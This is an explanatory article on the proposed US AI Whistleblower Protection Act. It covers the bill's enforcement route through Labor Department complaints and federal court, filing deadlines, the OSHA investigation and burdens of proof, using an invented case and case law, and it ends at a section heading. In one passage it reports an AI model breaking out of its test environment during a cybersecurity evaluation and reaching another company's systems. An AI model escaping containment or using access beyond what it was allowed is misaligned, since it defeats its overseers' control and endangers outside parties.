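# The Labor Department complaint and the move to federal court as an enforcement route for AI whistleblowers

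## What the bill proposes and where its procedure comes from

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill in the US Congress that would forbid employers to retaliate against workers who report certain dangers, security lapses and breaches of law connected with artificial intelligence. Retaliation means dismissing, demoting, threatening or otherwise mistreating a worker for making a protected report. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 as S. 1792, with Senator Chris Coons and four others, and a House version, H.R. 3460, was introduced the same day. Congress has enacted neither. Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would first file a complaint with the US Department of Labor, and could sue the employer in federal court if the department had issued no final decision within 180 days.

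Congress has used versions of this procedure for whistleblowers in aviation, corporate accounting, tax, banking and other fields for more than two decades. Nobody has brought a claim under the AI bill, but many people have brought claims under the procedure it borrows, and their experience is the best available guide to how an AI worker would fare. The stages are easier to follow with an invented case, in which the bill has become law and a company dismisses an AI researcher on 3 March 2027 after she reports a danger to a federal regulator.

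### What an employer may not do

Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), no employer could "discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass" or otherwise discriminate against a covered individual because of a protected report. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Including former workers matters because blacklisting usually starts after the job has ended. Almost anyone in commerce who pays for work counts as an employer, so a hospital that buys a diagnostic model would have the same duties as the laboratory that built it.

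The bill covers two kinds of subject matter. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse in security through which someone could steal or otherwise acquire AI at or beyond the state of the art. An "AI violation" is any breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

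The second limb is the unusual one. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers only government employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that federal protections for private-sector workers generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most warnings about AI safety fall outside them. Its example is an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and told a government body might have had no broken law to point to.

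Under that limb, though, a danger alone is not a violation; the company must also have failed to respond to it. A worker who goes to a regulator on the day she spots a problem, before anyone at the company has had a chance to act, is in a weaker position than one who raised it internally and got no response. The hypothetical researcher should therefore have told the regulator both what the danger was and what her company had failed to do about it. She does not have to be right on either point, as long as her belief is reasonable.

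The bill protects a worker who reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, members or committees of Congress, her own supervisor, or anyone else at the employer whom she reasonably believes to have authority to look into the matter or deal with it. It also protects testimony and other help in an official investigation. It does not list journalists or the general public as protected recipients. Sayidali and colleagues open with Daniel Kokotajlo, the OpenAI researcher who in 2024 put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He wanted to be free to warn the public, and the bill would not have protected a public warning as such.

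The bill would have weakened restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, at least for reports to officials. The Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025) gave these agreements as the reason for the legislation, since they deter current and former employees from going to the federal government. Under the bill's last clause, no contract, policy or condition of employment can waive or alter the rights the bill grants.

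### Where the bill stands

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day the bill was introduced, and it was still there in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) listing *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* showed no action on the House version after its introduction, as of early 2026. On 24 June 2026 Grassley and Coons submitted what Sayidali and colleagues describe as nearly identical protections as Senate amendment 6115 to the annual defense bill, S. 4784. The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", as it did with more than 200 others that day, according to the Congressional Record (2026). This routine order keeps an amendment on file in case a senator calls it up, and does not decide its merits. In July Senate Democrats blocked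 the defense bill from moving forward, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* reported, while the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, according to Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. In mid-October Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House's text with one that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved, so amendment 6115 had evidently not become part of a Senate-passed bill by then. It is unclear what has happened to the amendment in the seven weeks since. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses.

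### The two-step enforcement clause

The bill lets a worker enforce her right against retaliation in two forums. She has to start with a complaint to the Labor Department. If 180 days pass and the department has still made no final decision, she may take the employer to federal district court, whatever the sum at stake. Practitioners call this second step the kick-out because it moves the complaint from the department to court. The worker loses this option if someone shows that her own bad faith caused the delay.

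The bill contains little procedure of its own for the first step, the complaint to the Labor Department. It adopts the rules in section 42121(b) of title 49 of the United States Code, part of a 2000 aviation law known as AIR21, "including the legal burdens of proof". One small exception concerns notice. AIR21 requires the Secretary of Labor to notify the Federal Aviation Administration of each complaint, which would make no sense for a complaint about a language model, so the bill requires notice only to the persons named in the complaint and the employer. It does not require notice to any AI agency, so none would automatically learn of the researcher's case.

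In federal court, either party may demand a jury. The suit must be filed within six years of the violation and within three years of when the worker knew or should have known the material facts, with an outer limit of ten years. A worker who wins at the Labor Department or in court gets reinstatement with her old seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include her legal costs.

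The findings of the department's investigators become a final decision only if neither side objects within 30 days. If the investigators reject the researcher's complaint on day 100 and she objects in time, there is no final decision and she can still use the kick-out. If she does not object in time, the rejection becomes final and she can no longer go to court.

### Why a workplace safety agency handles the complaints

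AIR21 and the bill both assign retaliation complaints to the Secretary of Labor without naming an office to handle them. Successive Secretaries have delegated retaliation cases to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 forbade employers to punish workers who complained about unsafe conditions, so OSHA already had staff investigating retaliation when Congress passed further laws against it. OSHA now handles complaints under some 25 federal statutes, many of which have nothing to do with workplace safety.

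An investigator in the researcher's case would decide whether she reasonably believed that her company had failed to respond to a danger, whether the managers who dismissed her knew of her report, and whether the report played a part in their decision. The investigator would not have to rule on whether the model was dangerous. The questions about the managers' knowledge and motive are the same at a trucking company as at an AI laboratory. The question about the researcher's belief requires some understanding of machine learning, in which OSHA has no particular expertise.

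### From airlines to money laundering

The Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century (AIR21) protects airline workers who report breaches of air safety rules. Congress gave the Labor Department 60 days to investigate a complaint, gave either side 30 days to object to the findings, and required a final order within 120 days of the end of any hearing. The losing side could then go to a federal court of appeals. If the department missed its deadlines, AIR21 gave the worker no other forum.

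Two years later, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, or SOX. Section 806 protects employees of public companies who report fraud. It adopts AIR21's rules and burdens of proof by reference, as the AI bill does, and adds the 180-day kick-out. Under AIR21's deadlines, a 60-day investigation, an objection on the last permitted day and a final order 120 days after the hearing add up to 210 days, not counting the hearing or the wait for one. The department could therefore meet every AIR21 deadline and still miss the SOX one in any contested case, so the kick-out was always going to be open to workers who kept pursuing their claims.

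The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 amended SOX to extend the deadline for filing a complaint from 90 to 180 days and add a right to a jury trial. It also created a separate claim for people who report securities violations. They can sue in federal court without going to the Labor Department and can recover double back pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited that claim to people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so employees who have told only their boss must use SOX instead.

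Then Congress began to combine the two models. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019, which covers people who report tax underpayments, pairs SOX's Labor Department complaint and 180-day kick-out with Dodd-Frank's double back pay. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 (AMLA) does the same for people who report money laundering. It became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defense authorization act, the same kind of bill that Grassley and Coons chose for their amendment in 2026.

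AMLA's whistleblower section, 31 U.S.C. 5323(g), is clearly the bill's template. The bill forbids the same acts, and its enforcement clause is nearly identical, with the same complaint to the Secretary, 180-day wait, bad-faith condition, notice to everyone named, jury trial, time limits of six, three and ten years, and double back pay. The main addition is that the AI bill expressly covers independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues credit the defense-bill amendment with extending protection to contractors, but S. 1792 as introduced already does so.

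The bill and AMLA also treat arbitration a little differently. AMLA expressly says that an agreement made before a dispute cannot force that dispute into arbitration. The bill instead extends its ban on waivers to any agreement requiring arbitration "prior to seeking relief". Sayidali and colleagues read this as barring such clauses, which is the natural reading, though an employer's lawyer would probably argue that the quoted phrase leaves some of them enforceable.

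The bill also copies time limits of six, three and ten years that fit its procedure badly. They come from Dodd-Frank, where they make sense because a claimant goes straight to court and has no other deadline to meet. Under AMLA and the bill, a worker must complain to the Labor Department before going to court. Neither text sets a deadline for that complaint, so AIR21's 90 days apply. A worker who relies on the bill's "6 years" and waits more than 90 days to complain will lose her claim.

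| Law | Deadline for the complaint | Kick-out | Jury | Back pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR21 (2000) | 90 days | None | No | Single |
| SOX (2002) | 180 days (90 before 2010) | After 180 days | Yes, expressly since 2010 | Single |
| AMLA (2021) | 90 days, through AIR21 | After 180 days | Yes | Double |
| The bill | 90 days, through AIR21 | After 180 days | Yes | Double |

The bill thus has the most generous remedy in the table and the shortest time in which to claim it.

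### The route from complaint to judgment

Five bodies can have a hand in a case. OSHA investigates. An administrative law judge, or ALJ, is a Labor Department judge who holds a hearing and decides the case afresh, without deference to what OSHA found. The Administrative Review Board, or ARB, hears appeals from the ALJs on the Secretary's behalf, and its ruling is normally the department's final decision. The federal courts of appeals review that decision. The federal district courts, where trials take place, come in only through the kick-out. A complaint that went the whole way would pass through these stages:

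1. The worker files a complaint with OSHA.
2. OSHA investigates and issues findings. If it sees reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred, it also issues a preliminary order, which can include taking the worker back.
3. Either side may object within 30 days and have a hearing before an ALJ.
4. The side that loses before the ALJ may petition the ARB.
5. The side that loses before the ARB may ask a federal court of appeals to review the decision.
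6. At any point in stages 2 to 4, once 180 days have passed since the filing without a final decision, the worker may leave the department and sue in a district court.

The sixth item is optional, and a worker who is doing well before an ALJ may prefer to stay there. She also cannot go to district court early. If the researcher had filed her complaint on 3 March 2027, the day she was dismissed, she would have had to wait until the end of August.

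## Filing the complaint: the deadline, the contents and the mistakes that end a case

Under the bill, a researcher dismissed on 3 March 2027 would have until 1 June 2027 to complain to the Labor Department. This 90-day deadline comes from AIR21 and is not stated in the bill itself.

### Ninety days, by way of aviation law

The U.S. Senate text borrows AIR21's procedure with exceptions for notice and relief, but it doesn't change the filing deadline. Under the first paragraph of the borrowed section, in the U.S. Code's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, a worker may file "not later than 90 days after the date on which such violation occurs".

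OSHA has already had to settle the same question for AMLA, which also states no filing deadline. OSHA's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act* (2025) applied AIR21's 90 days. OSHA's *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2022) had already listed AMLA among the statutes with a 90-day deadline.

When Congress wants to borrow AIR21's procedure but allow more time, it writes the longer deadline into the new law. SOX sets its own deadline of 180 days, and so does the Federal Railroad Safety Act, as OSHA (2015) explained in its rule for rail and transit workers. I think a judge would reject a late filer's argument that Congress would probably not have allowed six years to sue but only three months to file the complaint. The six-year clause covers only an action "under paragraph (1)(B)", which is the court suit, and AMLA has the same odd combination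 of deadlines.

A whistleblower who first reads the bill in July 2027 has already missed her 1 June deadline for complaining to the Labor Department, and she can sue only after making that complaint. She may not realize this, because the bill also gives her three years from the day she learned the facts, which she takes to mean that she can wait until March 2030.

One dismissal can also be subject to several filing deadlines. If the researcher's report also concerned a hazard to laboratory staff, she would have 30 days, until 2 April, to file under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. If her company is publicly traded and she also reported that it was misleading shareholders, she would have until 30 August to file under SOX. She could therefore still bring a SOX claim if she missed the 1 June deadline, though with single back pay. She does not have to work out which laws apply, because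 OSHA's staff do that when they screen the complaint.

The filing period starts the day after the worker learns of the employer's decision. If the last day falls on a weekend or a federal holiday, she has until the next business day. The researcher gets no extension because her last day, 1 June 2027, is a Tuesday, the day after Memorial Day. A complaint counts as filed on the date it is postmarked, emailed, submitted through the online form or made by telephone.

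### When the clock starts

The 90 days start once the employer has made its decision and told the worker, which may be weeks before she stops working. The AIR21 regulations use the words "both made and communicated to the complainant". OSHA applies the same rule under AMLA and traces it to *Delaware State College v. Ricks* (1980), in which the Supreme Court counted from the day a college told a professor it had denied him tenure, though he taught for another year.

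Suppose the company tells the researcher on 3 February 2027 that her job will end on 3 March. Her filing deadline is 4 May. If she counts from her last day at work, she will file on 1 June, 28 days late.

Shashi Mehrotra, a project manager at General Electric (GE), lost his dismissal claim in much this way. GE told him on 29 April 2019 that it would lay him off in June, and he complained to OSHA under SOX on 17 December 2020. He argued that his employment had ended only on 30 June 2020, when GE's period for rehiring him without a break in service expired. In the Second Circuit's *Mehrotra v. U.S. Dep’t of Lab* (2026), all three judges found the claim too late. The majority counted 180 days from the notice, so he had until 26 October 2019. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had also counted from notice in a 2010 SOX case.

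Mehrotra had applied for at least fifty other jobs at GE by 16 March 2020, when he complained internally that nobody would take him back. The majority held that he knew or should have known by that date that GE was refusing to rehire him, so four more rejections after 20 June 2020 did not restart the filing period. Judge Beth Robinson dissented, relying on *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002), in which the Supreme Court treated each refusal to hire as a separate act with its own deadline. She also pointed out that SOX counts from when a worker "became aware" of the violation, not from when he should have become aware of it.

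Her point about separate refusals would help an AI worker, because AIR21 counts the 90 days from when the violation "occurs", much like the discrimination statute in *Morgan*. AIR21 has no wording about awareness, so her point about that would not help. Whether each refusal has its own deadline matters because the AI bill expressly forbids blacklisting and there are few frontier laboratories. Until other courts address the question, the safe course is to file within 90 days of the first rejection that looks like retaliation.

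Filing at the first suspicion is also risky, because there may be too little evidence. In *Jaludi v. Citigroup* (2023), a former Citigroup employee claimed that a headhunter stopped replying to him because the bank had blacklisted him, but the Third Circuit found nothing connecting the two. Mehrotra had fifty rejections as evidence, but by then he was running out of time.

### Several acts, several deadlines

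Retaliation often comes in steps, and each step normally has its own deadline. If the company had demoted the researcher on 15 January and dismissed her on 3 March, a complaint filed on 1 June would be in time for the dismissal and 47 days late for the demotion. She could still cite the demotion as evidence of the company's motive, but she could not recover the pay it cost her.

Workers have tried to get around this by calling the whole series one continuing violation. In November 2014, Erin Daly told Citigroup's lawyers and personnel staff that her supervisor kept pressing her for inside information. Less than two weeks later, the bank told her it was dismissing her. It then filed a form with the securities industry's regulator, where other firms could look it up, giving reasons that she called false and defamatory. Daly argued that the violation continued for as long as the form kept her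 out of work. In *Daly v. Citigroup Inc* (2019), the Second Circuit disagreed. It held that the dismissal and the form were discrete acts, and that lasting harm from an act does not extend the time for complaining about it.

If a worker faces new retaliation after filing, the OSHA manual lets her amend her complaint freely during the filing period. After that, investigators should accept an amendment that reasonably relates to the original complaint, provided the investigation is still open and the addition would not unduly delay it. Otherwise, she needs to file a new complaint within 90 days of the new retaliation.

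### Excuses for filing late

OSHA and the courts can pause ("toll") the filing deadline, but they rarely do. The manual's examples show how narrow the exceptions are.

| | Can extend the deadline | Does not extend it |
|---|---|---|
| What the employer hid | The act itself, such as a secret note barring promotion | Only the true reason for the act |
| What the employer promised | Repeated assurances that the worker would get her job back | Settlement talks alone |
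| The worker's situation | A debilitating illness, or a disaster that made filing impossible | Not knowing about the deadline |
| Complaints to another agency | A timely retaliation complaint to an agency that cannot compensate her | The same complaint to an agency that can |
| Other steps | A written agreement with the employer to extend the time | A lawsuit, grievance, arbitration or unemployment claim |

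The manual is guidance for investigators and gives workers no rights, so an administrative law judge can take a stricter view.

The 90 days run from when an employee learns that she has lost her job, which helps an employer who gives a false reason for the dismissal. Suppose the researcher's company tells her in March that it is cutting costs, and she learns in August that a manager had been forwarding her report to colleagues with angry comments. Her 90 days still ran from March. Mehrotra similarly argued that he had learned of GE's scheme only in February 2021, during OSHA's investigation, but the Second Circuit observed that he had filed his complaint about it two months earlier.

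The row about other agencies is the most likely to apply to an AI worker, who may already be talking to a regulator. Proskauer's *ARB Denies Equitable Tolling of 180 Day Statute of Limitations Under SOX* describes the case of Xanthopoulos, an investment consultant whose employer dismissed him in October 2017. He made several filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission but complained to OSHA only after 350 days. The Administrative Review Board held that the earlier filings did not excuse the delay, and the Seventh Circuit upheld that decision in 2021. For the researcher, sending the regulator more evidence about the danger would not extend her deadline. Writing to the regulator within 90 days to complain about her dismissal might preserve her claim if the regulator has no power to compensate her, but a telephone call to OSHA is much safer.

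### What the complaint has to contain

Filing is easy. OSHA accepts complaints online, by post, by telephone or in person, in any language, and someone else may file with the worker's consent. There is no required form, and she need not name the statute. The complaint, together with what she adds in a screening interview, should give some details on four points:

- she made a report that the law protects;
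- the employer knew or suspected that she had made it;
- the employer then did something to her, on a stated date;
- it did so at least partly because of the report.

Under the AI bill, the description of the report needs the most care, since a researcher who saw no law broken has to describe the company's failure to respond as well as the danger. It can also be hard to show that the company knew about the report. A worker who went to a regulator in confidence has to explain how the company found out, or why it suspected her. She might point to a manager's question about the regulator, or to a security review of her account the week before she lost her job. At this stage she has to say only enough for OSHA to open an investigation, and close timing between the report and the dismissal can be enough to suggest that one led to the other.

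A complaint can still fail at the screening stage. If something is missing, OSHA usually gives the worker ten days to supply it. If she does not return calls and emails, staff may close the file. She then has ten days, or the rest of the filing period if that is longer, to revive it. A researcher who goes travelling after filing could lose her claim this way.

OSHA staff may also tell the whistleblower that her complaint does not meet the requirements and ask her to agree to close it. If she agrees, the employer never hears of the complaint, but she gives up the right to object. If she refuses, OSHA formally dismisses the complaint and tells the employer. Refusing is still the better choice if she wants to pursue the case, because she can then challenge the dismissal before an administrative law judge.

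### Whom to name

The manual advises naming every relevant employer, including contractors and staffing agencies. The AI bill complicates this by defining an employer as a person in commerce who pays a worker "in exchange for the covered individual providing work to the person". A researcher placed through a staffing firm fits this definition badly, because the firm pays her but the laboratory gets the work. Each could say that the other was her employer, so she should name both.

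It is less clear whether the bill makes managers personally liable. Under SOX and several other laws, an official with the power to dismiss a worker can be liable for doing so. The bill's definition of an employer mentions officers and employees, but it also requires that the employer pay the worker, and managers do not usually pay their staff themselves. Naming the manager in the complaint takes little effort and preserves the argument that the manager is liable.

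### What a late or incomplete complaint does to the court case

A worker must complain to the Labor Department before suing, a rule that lawyers call the exhaustion requirement. In *Jaludi*, the worker sued in 2015 but did not complain to the Labor Department until 2018, and the Third Circuit counted both the early suit and the late complaint as errors.

The complaint also limits what the researcher can sue about. In *Wallace v. Tesoro* (2015), the Fifth Circuit confined a SOX suit to matters that an OSHA investigation of the worker's complaint could reasonably have covered. If the researcher complains only about her dismissal and later sues over a bad reference as well, the company will ask the judge to dismiss the claim about the reference. Anyone she sues without having named them in the complaint can make a similar objection, and OSHA warns investigators in its manual that omitting an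 employer may put in doubt whether the worker has exhausted her administrative remedies.

The courts disagree about how serious the defect is. In *Daly v. Citigroup Inc*, the plaintiff sued on 28 November 2016, almost two years after her dismissal, and said she had filed with OSHA the same day, but OSHA received the complaint the following March. The Second Circuit held that exhaustion is jurisdictional, meaning that a federal court has no power to hear a SOX claim without it, because Congress had put the requirement and the grant of jurisdiction in the same sentence. In *Jaludi v. Citigroup*, the Third Circuit refused to follow *Daly* because the Supreme Court had since held, in *Boechler v. Commissioner* (2022), that sharing a sentence is not enough to make a requirement jurisdictional. The Third Circuit treated exhaustion and the filing deadline as ordinary procedural rules.

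Both workers lost anyway. The difference would matter to someone who had a good excuse or whose employer failed to object in time, because a judge can excuse a procedural error but not a lack of jurisdiction. The AI bill's kick-out sentence closely follows the one in SOX, so the same disagreement would apply to the bill. The Third Circuit's view looks stronger on the deadline under the bill than under SOX, because the 90-day limit is in a separate statute.

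### The employer gets a copy

A worker cannot pursue this route anonymously. AIR21 requires the Labor Department to tell the people she names about the allegations and the substance of her evidence. In practice, OSHA sends them the complaint, with redactions where appropriate, and a summary of anything she added in the interview. It also asks both sides to send each other anything they submit later. She should write the complaint expecting her former managers and their lawyers to read every line.

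Sending the company a complaint that contains its own secrets causes little difficulty, because it already knows them. The problem arises if the whistleblower has also named a staffing firm or another outsider, who would receive those secrets too.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a whistleblower some protection. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), she is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include a secret in a document filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding. If she sues for retaliation, she may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms. The protection also covers contractors and consultants.

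The immunity depends on a suspected violation of law, while the AI bill also protects reports of dangers that break no law. A researcher who gives a regulator secret test results about a lawful but dangerous model may therefore be protected against dismissal and still face a trade secret claim. Her position is better when she complains to OSHA, because the retaliation she is reporting would itself be unlawful. The immunity also does not excuse how she got the material. If she copied files from a system she had no permission to open, she could be liable for that, and the bill protects only a "lawful act".

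Classified information is a much greater risk. Section 1833(b) is a defence to trade secret claims but not to criminal charges for disclosing classified material. The bill has no special procedure for classified complaints, and the OSHA investigator and the company's outside lawyers might lack clearances. Technical data under export controls raises similar problems if a foreign national at one of the named companies reads it.

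The complaint needs very little sensitive technical detail. The researcher can state when and to which official she reported a security danger in a model under development, that her managers had known of the danger for weeks and done nothing, and that they dismissed her after learning of her report. She can leave out the model's architecture, the test transcripts and the method of attack. Before sending anything sensitive, she can ask the investigator how to hand it over.

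## The OSHA investigation: the steps, the burden of proof and the early reinstatement order

AIR21's 60-day limit on the investigation runs from the day the Labor Department receives the complaint. If the researcher files on 3 March 2027, OSHA's findings are due on 2 May. The department faces no penalty for missing that date, and it usually misses it. Even a quick investigator would struggle to meet the deadline under OSHA's 2022 manual. The company gets 20 days to answer the complaint, the investigator can take up to 30 days to interview the researcher, and the company gets ten more days to respond before OSHA orders it to reinstate her. Together these steps can take 60 days, which leaves no time to screen the complaint, interview her colleagues or write the findings.

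OSHA might not investigate these complaints for much longer. Its budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would move retaliation complaints under every law except the Occupational Safety and Health Act to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department, along with 38 of OSHA's 114 whistleblower staff. AI whistleblower complaints would presumably go there too. According to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, the department has not explained how the new office would run its investigations. AIR21's rules would still apply, but the office could rewrite the manual.

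### From screening to findings

The 2022 manual told staff to contact everyone who filed a complaint. In March 2026, after a pilot, OSHA permanently allowed staff to close some complaints on a first reading, without an interview. Alaska OSH's *Whistleblower Complaint Intake Closure Procedures* (2026) reprints the federal directive. Staff may close a complaint if, on its face, it falls outside the laws OSHA enforces, came in too late, or raises a safety concern without alleging retaliation. The worker then has 15 days to reply. If she misses that deadline, she has to file again, and by then her 90 days to file may be over.

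A worker who uses the online form to describe a dangerous model and mentions her dismissal only briefly could easily look like someone raising a safety concern. Her opening lines should state that she was dismissed, when it happened and how it is connected to her report.

If the complaint passes screening, OSHA opens a case and writes to both sides. It tells the company to keep all records relating to the case, including emails, notes and video, and asks for a position statement, the company's written explanation of what it did. Investigators should not rely on anything in the statement unless the company backs it with evidence or the worker accepts it. They also ask for documents such as disciplinary records and the policy the company says she broke.

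OSHA cannot make the company hand those documents over. It can issue subpoenas under only three of the laws it enforces, which cover workplace safety, asbestos and health insurance. Neither AIR21 nor the bill gives it that power. If the company refuses, the investigator can warn it that OSHA may decide the case without its input, or may infer that the missing documents would have hurt it. This is a serious weakness in an AI case, because most of the evidence will be in the company's chat messages and access logs. If a researcher also has a timely claim under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, OSHA can subpoena information about that claim.

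The investigator then asks the researcher for her rebuttal, which she can give in an interview or in writing. If the company says it was cutting costs, she can point out that nobody else on her team lost a job. Investigators who give the company extra time for its statement should give her about as much for her reply.

Colleagues who are not managers can talk to the investigator in private, without the company's lawyer. OSHA keeps their names confidential as far as the law allows, though a judge may order their disclosure at or near trial. The company's lawyer normally attends interviews with managers, but a manager who wants to help the researcher can also ask for a private interview. These interviews matter more because OSHA has no subpoena power, and a colleague can describe a message that the company has declined to produce.

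A supervisor can approve most dismissals, but a merit finding, which is a finding for the worker, also needs a regional manager's approval and a consultation with the department's lawyers. The national office reviews the cases it considers significant, which would probably include the first case under a new AI law. Before issuing findings, the investigator holds a closing conference with the side that is about to lose and explains why. OSHA's *Policy Documents* lists a new pilot on these conferences, dated 3 August 2026.

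Once the 60 days have passed, a worker can ask OSHA to stop investigating and decide on the evidence it has. OSHA may agree if that evidence does not show reasonable cause, or if it favors her so strongly that further investigation would not change the result. If OSHA dismisses the complaint this way, its letter does not discuss the evidence, so the company cannot later quote the agency's reasons for rejecting her claim. She still has only 30 days to object.

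### What the researcher has to show

OSHA needs less evidence to find for the worker than a judge would after a hearing. Its standard is reasonable cause, which means that the claim could succeed at a hearing, and the investigator can leave some conflicts between witnesses unresolved. The worker now needs evidence on the four points that her complaint had to allege: the report, the employer's knowledge of it, the harm, and the connection between the report and the harm.

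Suppose the researcher told a federal regulator on 22 February 2027 about a security danger in a model under development, and added that her managers had known for weeks and done nothing. The company dismissed her nine days later. In the strong version of her case, she had good reviews and the company says it was cutting costs. In the weak version, her manager had rated her poorly in September 2026 and, in January, had put her on an improvement plan that ended on 26 February.

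Her report is the same in both versions, but the bill also requires that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete this requirement. They write for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank. They argue that it gives the worker two things to prove and lets the company point to any response, however cosmetic. This overstates the burden a little, since the worker needs only a reasonable belief on both points. But the bill does not define an appropriate response, so an investigator with no background in machine learning would have to judge whether a reasonable researcher could consider an open ticket and a scheduled meeting inadequate.

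Someone who took part in or influenced the decision must have known of the report or suspected it. The manual gives the example of a complaint about a plant's only lathe, where the company can guess that the lathe's only operator made it. OSHA could reason the same way if the regulator asked the company about a test that only three people had run. The requirement is also met if an executive who knows nothing of the report signs the dismissal, as long as a supervisor who did know recommended it because of the report.

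Dismissal counts as harm. Lesser acts also count if they could discourage a reasonable employee from reporting, and the manual's examples include a transfer to less interesting work. Keeping a researcher employed but taking her off frontier models might well meet that standard.

The two versions differ on the connection. If she had good reviews, the nine days are strong evidence, because nothing else happened in that time that would explain the dismissal. Her case is stronger still if the company changes its explanation, say from cost cutting to poor performance, since investigators treat shifting explanations as a sign that the real reason is something else.

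If the researcher had poor reviews, the same nine days would mean much less, because her improvement plan was due to end during them. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), a discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that an employer's going ahead with something it was already considering is not evidence of retaliation. The researcher would need other evidence, such as a hostile message about the regulator or proof that a colleague who failed the same kind of plan got another month.

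How much of a connection she needs depends on the law. OSHA applies three tests.

| Test | What the worker must show | What the employer must then show to avoid liability | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing factor | The report affected the decision in some way | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway | AIR21, SOX, AMLA, the bill |
| Motivating factor | The report was a substantial factor | That it would more likely than not have done the same anyway | Six environmental laws |
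| But-for cause | The employer would not have acted without the report | Nothing separate | Occupational Safety and Health Act and two others |

The bill uses the test most favorable to workers, and Gitau and colleagues count it among the bill's strengths.

### The employer's defense

Suppose the researcher with poor reviews finds a message of 24 February in which her manager told the personnel department that, after the business with the regulator, he saw no point in extending her plan. The message shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, even if her work was also bad. The company can still win, but only if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. OSHA takes "clear and convincing" to mean "highly probable or reasonably certain". Proof that the company would more likely than not have dismissed her anyway would be enough under the environmental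 laws, but it isn't enough here.

The company must also show that it would have dismissed the employee without the whistleblowing, not just that it was entitled to. A poor review proves it had grounds for dismissal, but employers keep plenty of people with poor reviews. The investigator will ask whether the review was accurate, whether the company followed its own disciplinary procedure, and how it treated others in the same position. If three other researchers failed improvement plans that winter and all lost their jobs within a week, the company probably wins, but if two of them got more time, it probably loses.

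In the strong version, the company would need documents from before 22 February showing that it had already picked her job for the cuts. A spreadsheet from March would not help.

AIR21 applies the same test twice, the first time to decide whether OSHA may investigate. The worker must make an initial showing on the four elements, and OSHA must drop the investigation if the employer proves its defense at that stage. A company with a complete file on a poor performer therefore has good reason to send all of it with its position statement, while a company with a thin file has less reason to cooperate, because OSHA cannot compel it to.

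### *Murray v. UBS* and the question of intent

Until 2024 it was unclear whether a worker also had to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Trevor Murray wrote research on commercial mortgage-backed securities for customers of the bank UBS. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told his supervisor that trading desk leaders were pressing him to slant his reports. The supervisor, who had recently given him a very good review, then recommended removing him, and UBS dismissed him in February 2012. Murray complained to the Labor Department under SOX, used the kick-out, and won a jury verdict in 2017. The Second Circuit threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent.

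In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. A SOX whistleblower has to prove that the protected report was a contributing factor, but doesn't have to prove retaliatory intent separately. The ruling covers the same AIR21 test that the bill borrows. UBS had warned that without an intent requirement, innocent employers would be liable. The Court answered that the employer's defense protects them, and that Congress had deliberately chosen a framework less protective of employers than one based on motive.

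A researcher does not have to show that her manager was angry about her report. A manager at an AI company may well agree with her about the danger and bear her no ill will, but if he dismisses her because the regulator's questions are taking up the team's time, he has still dismissed her because of her report.

The case went back to the Second Circuit, which threw out the verdict again in February 2025, by two votes to one, and ordered a new trial 13 years after Murray lost his job. This time the majority objected to the trial judge's instruction that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The majority thought a jury could then find for Murray because whistleblowing tends to get people dismissed, even if it had not affected his own dismissal.

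The trial judge's wording is nearly the same as the definition in OSHA's manual, which comes from *Marano v. Department of Justice*, a 1993 Federal Circuit decision. But the manual also requires that the report actually affected the outcome in some way, and the Second Circuit wanted the jury to be told this. The 2025 ruling should therefore change little at OSHA. It matters more to a worker who reaches a jury in New York, if the court there applies the AIR21 test to her claim at all.

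### Should the law presume retaliation for 90 days?

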